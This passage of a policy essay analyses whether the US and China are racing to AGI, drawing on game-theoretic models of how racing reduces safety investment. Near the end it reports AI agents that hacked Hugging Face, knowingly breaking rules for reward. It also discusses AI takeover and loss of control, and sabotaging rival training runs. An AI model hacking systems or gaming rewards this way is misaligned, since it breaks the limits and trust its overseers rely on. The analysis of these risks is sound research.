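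Founders also say such things to attract staff and investors, so it helps to look at what they spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Chan. The average per company is about nine times Alibaba's planned yearly spending.

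Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition when a company cannot buy what it wants. By May 2026, companies had asked to send 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China. Those chips would have provided more computing power than the whole country had, according to an April estimate by ChinaTalk. Some of the requests may have been speculative, but the number is hard to explain if Chinese companies do not care about large-scale computing.

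Chan thinks Chinese developers are racing in efficiency, adoption and physical integration instead. His example of efficiency is quantization, which means storing each of a model's numbers in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory. Moonshot builds this into training, so its model runs in the 4-bit format from the start. For adoption, he points out that developers have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Physical integration includes robotaxis, humanoid robots and a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate other apps.

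Efficiency is a way of competing for the same goal with fewer chips, because a laboratory that saves memory can use it to build a better model. Chan himself partly attributes the efficiency to the shortage of chips. Adoption and robots look more like separate goals, though robots could also lead to AGI if some prominent Chinese scientists are right. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, both think that a machine needs a body to become generally intelligent.

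### Where a finish line might be

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that AI has no single finish line because the two countries are competing in many fields at once. They are trying to build the best models, control computing infrastructure, get other countries to use their technology, and put AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one field does not guarantee a lead in another. Kahl therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced services and Chinese firms ahead in cheap models and intelligent machines. In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations.

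Kahl's argument depends on AI remaining a collection of fairly separate technologies. If a model became good enough to design better chips, robots and factories, a lead in models would spread to those other fields, though someone would still have to build its designs. People who believe AGI is close expect roughly this, so listing the fields in which the countries now compete will not persuade them.

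Drawing on 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses in China, Alvin Graylin reaches a view similar to Kahl's in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He distinguishes four kinds of race. A simple race is run to a benchmark, while an arms race depends on secrecy and denial. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners. In a platform race, companies compete without end to get others to build on their products. Graylin thinks the United States is investing heavily in benchmarks and denial, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms.

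He also compares the situation to the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. In Graylin's version, the United States is pursuing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. The comparison is flawed because nobody has shown that building superintelligence takes two countries. One country might succeed alone, which is what worries people who think there is a race. Graylin's advice to cooperate makes more sense if the difficulty lies in building superintelligence safely.

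Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a lasting victory would require the leader to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. A race to the Moon is over once someone wins, but a country that comes second in AI can continue its research. A technical lead would not end the race by itself, because the leader would still have to decide to use it against a nuclear power.

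### How long a lead lasts

The next condition is that coming first is worth far more than coming second. A lead's value depends on what a country could do with it and how long it lasts, and AI leads have been short. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors which idea to pursue, because it proved that a model could do much better if it reasoned at length before replying. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that going faster can bring the follower closer, because the leader pays to find out what works.

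They name extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft as the best counterexamples. The leaders in both have kept their advantage for decades because it rests on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers cannot learn from a paper. AI is only partly like these technologies, because its methods spread like software but its chips are made with the lithography machines that China has failed to copy. An American lead that rests on chips should therefore last longer than one that rests on ideas. Distillation weakens even the lead in chips, since it gives Chinese laboratories some of the benefit of American chips.

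Graylin goes further and says that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk to two or three months. Most direct measurements show a gap of around half a year, so his figure is probably too low. He has better evidence that being first brings little commercial security. In 2025, the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month.

Armed forces may be too slow to benefit from a short lead in AI. Graylin says that approving a model for classified military work in the United States can take more than a year, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If so, China's armed forces could use newer models than America's even though Chinese laboratories are behind. But the reports cover only one case, and a government that believed it had a decisive weapon would presumably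 approve it faster.

Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence. The United States would then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence gave it an immediately decisive advantage.

### What automated AI research would change

An immediate advantage would most likely come from AI that does AI research. Better models would speed up the research, which would produce still better models, and progress might become very fast. Rendall and colleagues think this may already be starting, given how much AI companies now rely on AI to write their code.

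Arbel and Tokson reply that a durable lead would require exponential growth, and that research usually brings diminishing returns. They also expect chips, factories and electricity to limit progress. In that case, the follower would catch up once its own models could improve themselves.

Exponential growth would not actually be enough. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year in both countries and China is six and a half months behind. American laboratories then have about four times as much effective compute as Chinese ones, and they still have four times as much a year later. The lead grows only if growth itself speeds up. If automated research raised American growth to 100-fold a year, the ratio after six and a half months would be

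100^(6.5 / 12) ≈ 12

By then, Chinese laboratories would reach the point at which the Americans had sped up. If they could automate their research in the same way, the ratio would stay at about 12. It would keep rising only if American growth had sped up again in the meantime.

Chinese laboratories might not be able to do the same, because automated researchers run on chips. A laboratory with 16 times as much compute could run about 16 times as many of them and test far more of their ideas. Compute would then matter more than it does now. Ideas would also be harder to steal in time to be useful, since the leader could replace a method within weeks.

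### Whether each side responds to the other

The last condition is the easiest to observe. AI companies respond to foreign rivals. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. DeepSeek, in turn, had built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models.

The two governments respond to each other most clearly over chips. American export controls gave Beijing a reason to put chips first on its list for unconventional measures, and Chinese controls on rare earths led Washington to allow sales of the H20 again. The effect of the rivalry on military spending is less clear. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 while officials and contractors warned about China, but the request would probably have grown anyway as the technology improved.

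Both governments have also done things that make little sense in a race to AGI. The United States agreed to sell China the H200. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors took this as a sign that the United States had not consistently adopted a racing posture, but a month later it restricted China's use of rented chips. China discouraged its companies from buying some of the American chips on offer, whereas a government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would have accepted them all.

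Chinese companies also do not behave as if they were guarding a decisive weapon, since many publish their models for anyone to download. Graylin attributes this to business interests, saying that Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted programmers to build on its models.

This could change if Beijing made AGI its top priority. Graylin stresses that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another, but accepts that the state can still direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. The USCC, which proposed the AGI programme, gives a recent example in its *China Bulletin* (2026): Chinese leaders have pressed AI laboratories to use domestic hardware.

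Beijing could redirect engineers, money and existing chips within months. It could not produce many more chips in that time, because Huawei makes only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. China could therefore start racing quickly, but from behind. Rendall and his co-authors worry that talk in Washington of a race could itself convince Beijing to start racing.

### Who is racing

Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. They are easy to confuse because the same laboratories are important in both. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks only the companies are racing to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that most of them are headquartered in the United States and are racing each other.

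If a leading American company stopped work for two months, another American company would probably overtake it, because they are so close together. Chinese companies, at around half a year behind, would still be behind. An American company therefore has reason to hurry even if it never thinks about China. OpenAI overtook Google using the transformer, a neural network design that Google had published in 2017, years before either company was worried about Chinese models.

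In theory, too, companies can race without a rival state. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of firms competing to develop AGI. In the model, once the market passes a certain size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is probably because a firm that holds back loses the profits and is still exposed to the danger if another firm goes ahead. The model shows that such a race is possible, but it doesn't measure how much of the speed of AI development in Silicon Valley comes from it.

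China probably adds something to that speed. Its cheap models compete for American customers. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The Chinese threat also helps American companies argue for government support and lighter regulation. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be trying to beat each other if Chinese AI disappeared.

The governments compete more directly in military AI. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has called it a race in which "speed wins". Janes, which publishes defence intelligence, reports that China's new Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous weapons. As in any arms race, the two sides share a goal and have strong reasons to respond to each other, but there is no point at which one of them has won.

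### A verdict on each condition

Whether the two sides share a goal depends on whether the sides are governments or companies. Both governments want their country's technology to spread around the world and their armed forces to have the better AI. Some American officials have also treated AGI as the prize, but there is little public evidence that China's leaders do. Leading companies in both countries say they want AGI, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" applies much better to the Chinese state than to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

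Nobody has identified a finish line. Automated AI research could create one only if the leader's progress kept accelerating faster than the follower could copy it, or if the leader used a temporary advantage to stop its rival. Both are possible, but having AI do most of a laboratory's work would not guarantee either.

Coming first brings some advantage today, though the evidence suggests that it usually lasts for months. Automated research would increase that advantage sooner than it would create a finish line, because even a single burst of faster growth would make a lead of the same length worth more. If the burst were large enough, a six-month lead could matter a great deal without being permanent.

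Companies clearly adjust their pace to one another, and the American ones respond mostly to American rivals. The two governments respond strongly to each other over chips and have good reason to over weapons. They respond to each other much less over frontier models. China, for example, has passed up chips that would have sped up its own laboratories.

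## What winning would be worth, and the case for and against racing

A six-month lead in AI would be worth a great deal if the leader could use it to disarm everyone else, and much less if the follower caught up six months later. People who want the United States to race usually have the first outcome in mind, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the requirement that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted four years, would meet neither definition.

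### The argument for racing

The best-known case for racing is "Situational Awareness", which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his claims that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

The argument for racing has four premises: advanced AI could give its first owner a decisive advantage, a rival will pursue it whatever the United States does, the rival's victory would be very bad, and the United States can win without losing control of the system it builds. If any of these is false, there is much less reason to hurry. For example, a country with no determined rival could take its time.

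Aschenbrenner accepted that superintelligence would be dangerous. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thought a "healthy lead" would let the United States spend part of that lead on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

More recent defences tend to be shorter. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which describes racing but doesn't argue for it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps went further in a 2025 essay on how faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think AI could prevent some wars by reducing misperception and miscalculation.

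Perhaps the most careful recent version of the case for racing comes from its opponents Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who add three arguments for it before criticising it. First, AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so people benefit if it arrives sooner. Second, automated AI research could make progress so fast that a small lead becomes a large one. Third, safety researchers need advanced models to help with their work and to study, because findings about weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. The third argument is the hardest to dismiss, since it implies that slowing AI down would also slow the work that makes it safe.

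### Whether the winner would dominate

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence would have to increase military power suddenly and undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the increase were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene before it was complete.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They call the result a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which better cyberweapons or drones let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Subnuclear dominance would be a huge advantage, but a rival with working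 nuclear missiles could still refuse to surrender.

The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The history of missile defence gives his view some support, since the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s and could not build an impermeable shield. Missile defence is difficult because a retaliating state needs only a few warheads to get through.

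The value of winning also depends on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels of capability, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite a 2023 paper by Ding and Dafoe, who think military strength will continue to depend on manufacturing weapons in large numbers.

A follower can also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level 5 means being able to withstand a top-priority attack by a well-resourced state. Theft would make it harder for the leader to get far ahead, though it would not erase a lead in chips.

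The more automated research speeds up progress, the more a short lead would be worth. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at the earlier pace. That might well be enough for domination if the weapons could be built as quickly as the models improved. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very fast progress also makes loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI gets no advantage from being ahead.

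### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to have superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead.

The first danger is that a rival who expects to end up at the leader's mercy has good reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The leader could avoid an attack if the rival did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the rival would not be racing. The leader could try to hide the project, but such a large project is difficult to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected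 to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

If the rival can steal the leader's research, it keeps pace. Preventing the theft does not make the leader safe, because it gives the rival more reason to attack.

The more powerful an AI system is, the more valuable it is to the country that builds it, and the more dangerous it would be to lose control of it. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat that country's own. To give the country a decisive advantage over rivals who are not far behind, the system would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

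The remaining danger is that whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other citizens as the country had over its rivals. A race makes this danger worse by encouraging speed and secrecy.

The power that winning would give the United States weakens the premise that a rival's victory would be much worse. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, which is a reasonable fear about China. But an American victory would give the US government, or a few people within it, more power than anyone has ever had. The United States at least starts with elections and courts, so the risks are probably not equal. Still, a Chinese victory should be compared with the United States as it would be after winning, rather than as it is today.

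Katzke and Futerman use an example to show that the trap does not prove a state should hold back. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident of controlling it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 20 per cent for stopping, so a government that cares only about national survival builds.

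The answer depends heavily on treating human extinction and Chinese dominance as equally bad. Suppose extinction is k times as bad, that losing control means extinction, and that China would lose control as often as the United States, one time in ten. Stopping then brings a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance:

expected harm from building = 10k

expected harm from stopping = 2k + 18

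On these odds, a government should stop building if it thinks extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Even if it thinks the two are equally bad, it should stop if an agreement could bring the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent.

Governments have been much more cautious about the risk of extinction before. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The 10 per cent risk in the example is more than 30,000 times higher.

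### Why fear of catastrophe may not be enough

In the Cold War, fear of disaster helped to keep the peace because a state that held back was fairly safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic in a formula for when a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V* is how valuable victory must be to justify the strike, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. If we ignore I, victory must be worth at least as much as the damage when the strike has an even chance of success, and at least nine times as much when the chance is one in ten. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive.

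In the paper's model of an AGI race, a state that holds back is not safe. A system that escapes its developer's control threatens everyone, including states that refused to build one, and a state that loses to a rival with a controlled system cannot retaliate. So the threat of a worse catastrophe does not give either side the same reason to wait as it does under nuclear deterrence.

This may be the best formal argument for why rational governments would race despite the danger. But it assumes that the winner dominates completely and that one country's restraint doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe. Restraint might well reduce that chance if the rival is racing partly because it fears being overtaken.

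### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission that linked the rivalry with China to chipmaking, later joined Hendrycks and others in proposing another way to stop a race. They want states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them before they succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

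A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then interfere secretly, for example by having an insider alter the training data or a hacker degrade the training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power. It would turn to missile strikes on the data centre only later, and to wider hostilities last. A government that expected this response would have little reason to start a bid for dominance.

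Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the superpowers. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for it to finish. Burying the data centre would not solve the problem, because it could take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

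They also want to make the standoff less likely to turn into a war. Governments would say in advance how they would respond to particular actions. Companies would build large data centres away from cities. Inspectors would help distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service, and they might be AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules.

The threat works only if a rival can recognise a bid in time. A company could start automating its research in data centres it already has, and satellite photographs would not show the change. The rival would need information from inside the company. If automation made research ten times faster, the company would make ten months' worth of progress at the normal speed for every month the rival took to get that information.

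Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that spying would work, because one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the Slack messaging program is enough to get into most AI companies. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a leading project could use its own AI to find and repair such flaws. If secret sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced model was training there.

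Sabotage can also delay AI development only for a limited time. Researchers would keep improving their methods and manufacturers their chips, so developers might eventually no longer need giant data centres that are easy to attack.

The threat must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it is still a theory. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. A government might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then sabotage might no longer work.

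The same uncertainty affects agreements not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect these agreements to be verifiable because a project would need enormous, visible data centres. If a serious attempt to build it could look like ordinary business, both inspectors and saboteurs might miss it, and the argument that a country cannot risk waiting would be stronger.

### The decision matrix

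Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the choice to a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. They start with scores that reflect the case for racing, then change one score at a time. The scores below are for one country. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the lowest chance of the rival holding back at which this country should hold back too.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Chance needed to justify holding back |
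|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Greater danger if both race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Less benefit from winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | A tie at 100% |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |

The opening scores form a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

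The dangers of racing lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: AI that takes over because its goals conflict with ours, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly solve only the first. The lower score alone does not change the decision, since 1 is still better than 0.

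Doubts about whether the winner would dominate reduce the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. They are right that it is no longer strictly dominant, but racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

The change that matters most is the last one, which raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The game becomes a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt: each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected scores are:

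holding back = 5p

racing = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Holding back is better than racing if p, the chance that the rival stops, is above one third. At 50 per cent, holding back scores 2.5 and racing scores 2. At 20 per cent, holding back scores 1 and racing scores 1.4. So even the final matrix favours racing if the rival is unlikely to stop.

The score of 5 would create a trust dilemma even without the two earlier changes, though p would then have to be above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the increase by saying that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks, and that cooperation might also reduce the risk of military escalation. That is plausible for an agreement that works, but it means the matrix illustrates their confidence in cooperation and is not independent evidence for it.

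They warn readers to rely on the order of the scores, not the numbers. This is sensible because the threshold depends heavily on the numbers. Katzke and Futerman use scores of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, which reduces the threshold to 11 per cent. But if being dominated is treated as a catastrophe and scored −10 in the final matrix, the threshold rises to 85 per cent. Someone who fears Chinese dominance that much can accept all the other scores and still want to race.

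The calculation also treats the rival's choice as fixed, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. In the extreme case where the rival always races in response, racing scores 1, and a 20 per cent chance that the rival will respond to restraint is enough to justify holding back. The evidence that Beijing has not made superintelligence a national priority suggests that China's choice is still open to influence, but it does not show that China would stay out of the race if its companies came close to building it.

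Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. One reason is that extinction might be worse than domination. If so, a mutual race could score below 0, in which case a country should hold back even if its rival keeps racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Dung co-wrote, uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

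### The triple risk

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues restated the case against racing as the risks of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of the three authors, so the article is not independent support for the matrix, but it relies less on the assumption that superintelligence would bring world domination.

One risk of racing is losing, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. This is probably the weakest of the three risks for Washington now, given its large advantage in chips.

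Fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could start a war even if the fear was mistaken. Governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles and aircraft, so two countries might each enter a crisis expecting to win. One might also not know that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. Faster warfare would tempt governments to let machines make nuclear decisions, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was an early step in that direction. Because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips, an AI race would also add to the tension over the island, which the United States and China might fight about anyway.

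Rendall and colleagues think a deliberate preventive war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They worry more that suspicion and haste could turn some other crisis into a war.

Losing control of AI differs from the other risks because it would harm the loser of the race as well as the winner. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite the investigations into OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. That incident was far less serious than a takeover, but it counts against the premise that a country can win safely, because the agents came from one of the world's most advanced developers and were much less capable than a superintelligence.

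To get what it wants from a race, a country has to finish first, avoid war and keep control. If its chances of doing these were 80, 90 and 90 per cent, and independent of each other, it would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. Racing might still be better than letting a determined rival go ahead alone, but it is a much worse bet than one with an 80 per cent chance of success.

### Keeping a lead without seeking dominance

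Many people who reject a race to superintelligence still want the United States to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman say that a general technological advantage does not require such a race, and that in 2024 this was the dominant view in American politics.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the United States make advanced chips at home, build military drones, attract foreign AI scientists and write laws for AI agents. These measures would strengthen the country without a project to dominate everyone else, and would also protect it if Taiwan's chip factories stopped working.

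Supporters of this policy can tell those who favor racing that it gives a country much of the economic and military benefit of AI without giving rivals a reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues reply to those who want a voluntary moratorium that armed forces want some of the capabilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking. Without verification, each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself.

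But a rival may not be able to tell a lead from a bid for dominance. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Hendrycks and colleagues say that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. A lead long enough to give Aschenbrenner the time he wants for safety work might therefore also provoke sabotage.

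Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, but that seems less certain now that the largest data centres may both train models and serve customers.

A leader could try to reassure its rivals by accepting limits that would be painful for a state secretly seeking domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* covers several such "costly signals", including commitments that would be damaging to break and spending that a state cannot recover. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres might work the same way, since a government with a secret project would have more to lose from the visit. But inspectors could also learn things that help their own country copy the technology or sabotage it, so the leader would have to show enough to be believed without making its lead easier to take away.

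## Models of how a race lowers safety investment

The case against racing depends on the claim that countries take less care when they hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this intuitive claim a central assumption of their argument. Game theorists have tried to work out how much a race reduces safety, and under what conditions. Their models show what would make competitors more or less careful, but cannot measure how dangerous AI is.

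### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

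A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe a team that preferred the disaster.)

The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach one by repeatedly cutting their precautions slightly in response to each other, until none can gain by cutting further.

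### The leader's safety limit

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options. It can stay behind and hope that the leader's AI works, which is worth

(1 − e) × s

Or it can overtake. To make up the gap, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth

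s − Δ

The follower stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state this result with almost no algebra. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get the same expression as a special case of a more general model, and show that the follower chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety. For a lead of 0.25, the results are:

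| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0% |

The leader cannot do better in the middle row by choosing a higher safety level. If it chose 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind, but just under 0.35 by lowering its own safety to that level and winning, so it would overtake. At 0.5, both options are worth 0.25 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake.

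In this equilibrium, the follower never overtakes the leader, and the leader cuts its precautions only because the follower could. At the highest level of enmity, the leader can invest no more in safety than the size of its lead.

### Enmity and chip controls

American policy towards China affects both parts of Δ/e. Chip controls are meant to increase Δ. The race framing probably increases e, because people who believe that the winner will dominate the loser forever have little reason to welcome a rival's success, even if its AI is safe. Rendall and colleagues think that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable, as a state with high enmity does in the model.

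These effects can cancel out. If controls doubled a lead from 0.25 to 0.5, but enmity also doubled, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If China is the follower, that enmity is how bad Chinese leaders think a safe American victory would be. Hostile talk in Washington lowers safety in this model only if it makes Chinese leaders more afraid of losing. Chip controls could easily do that, since their stated purpose is to keep China behind.

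Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to companies and uses it as the basis for a clause committing firms to share any extraordinary profits from AI. In the model, this commitment lowers enmity (e) because the losers get part of the prize.

Even a large lead might not produce much safety. The leader in the model can use its lead only for safety, whereas a real leader could use it to release more products or get further ahead. Δ/e is therefore better read as an upper limit on safety than as a prediction. A lead may also be hard to keep. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, rejects proposals to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord expects key ideas to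 leak even if security is as tight as it was at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and leave little time for that work.

### Knowing too much about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

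| Enmity and maximum capability | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher μ means that who wins depends more on differences in ability and less on cutting corners. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that does not know its position in the race cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but it knows that doing so makes its own AI more dangerous.

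Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities or only their own depends on the other conditions. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, a strong leader also takes risks if a rival is close behind. At least when μ is high, races with a close rival are more common than races in which every team is weak, so private information tends to be safer. But when enmity and μ are both low, as in the last row, open information is safer.

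This seems to be an argument for secrecy, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep what they know secret in some situations. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Later models suggest that their result also depends on the better team always winning and each team making only one choice.

### Races decided partly by luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the first of these. In their model, a team that is ahead is more likely to win but can still lose:

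chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here the lead is the difference between the two teams' scores after accounting for each team's safety investment, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.25, the leading team wins 56 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 92 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leading team's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent and the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

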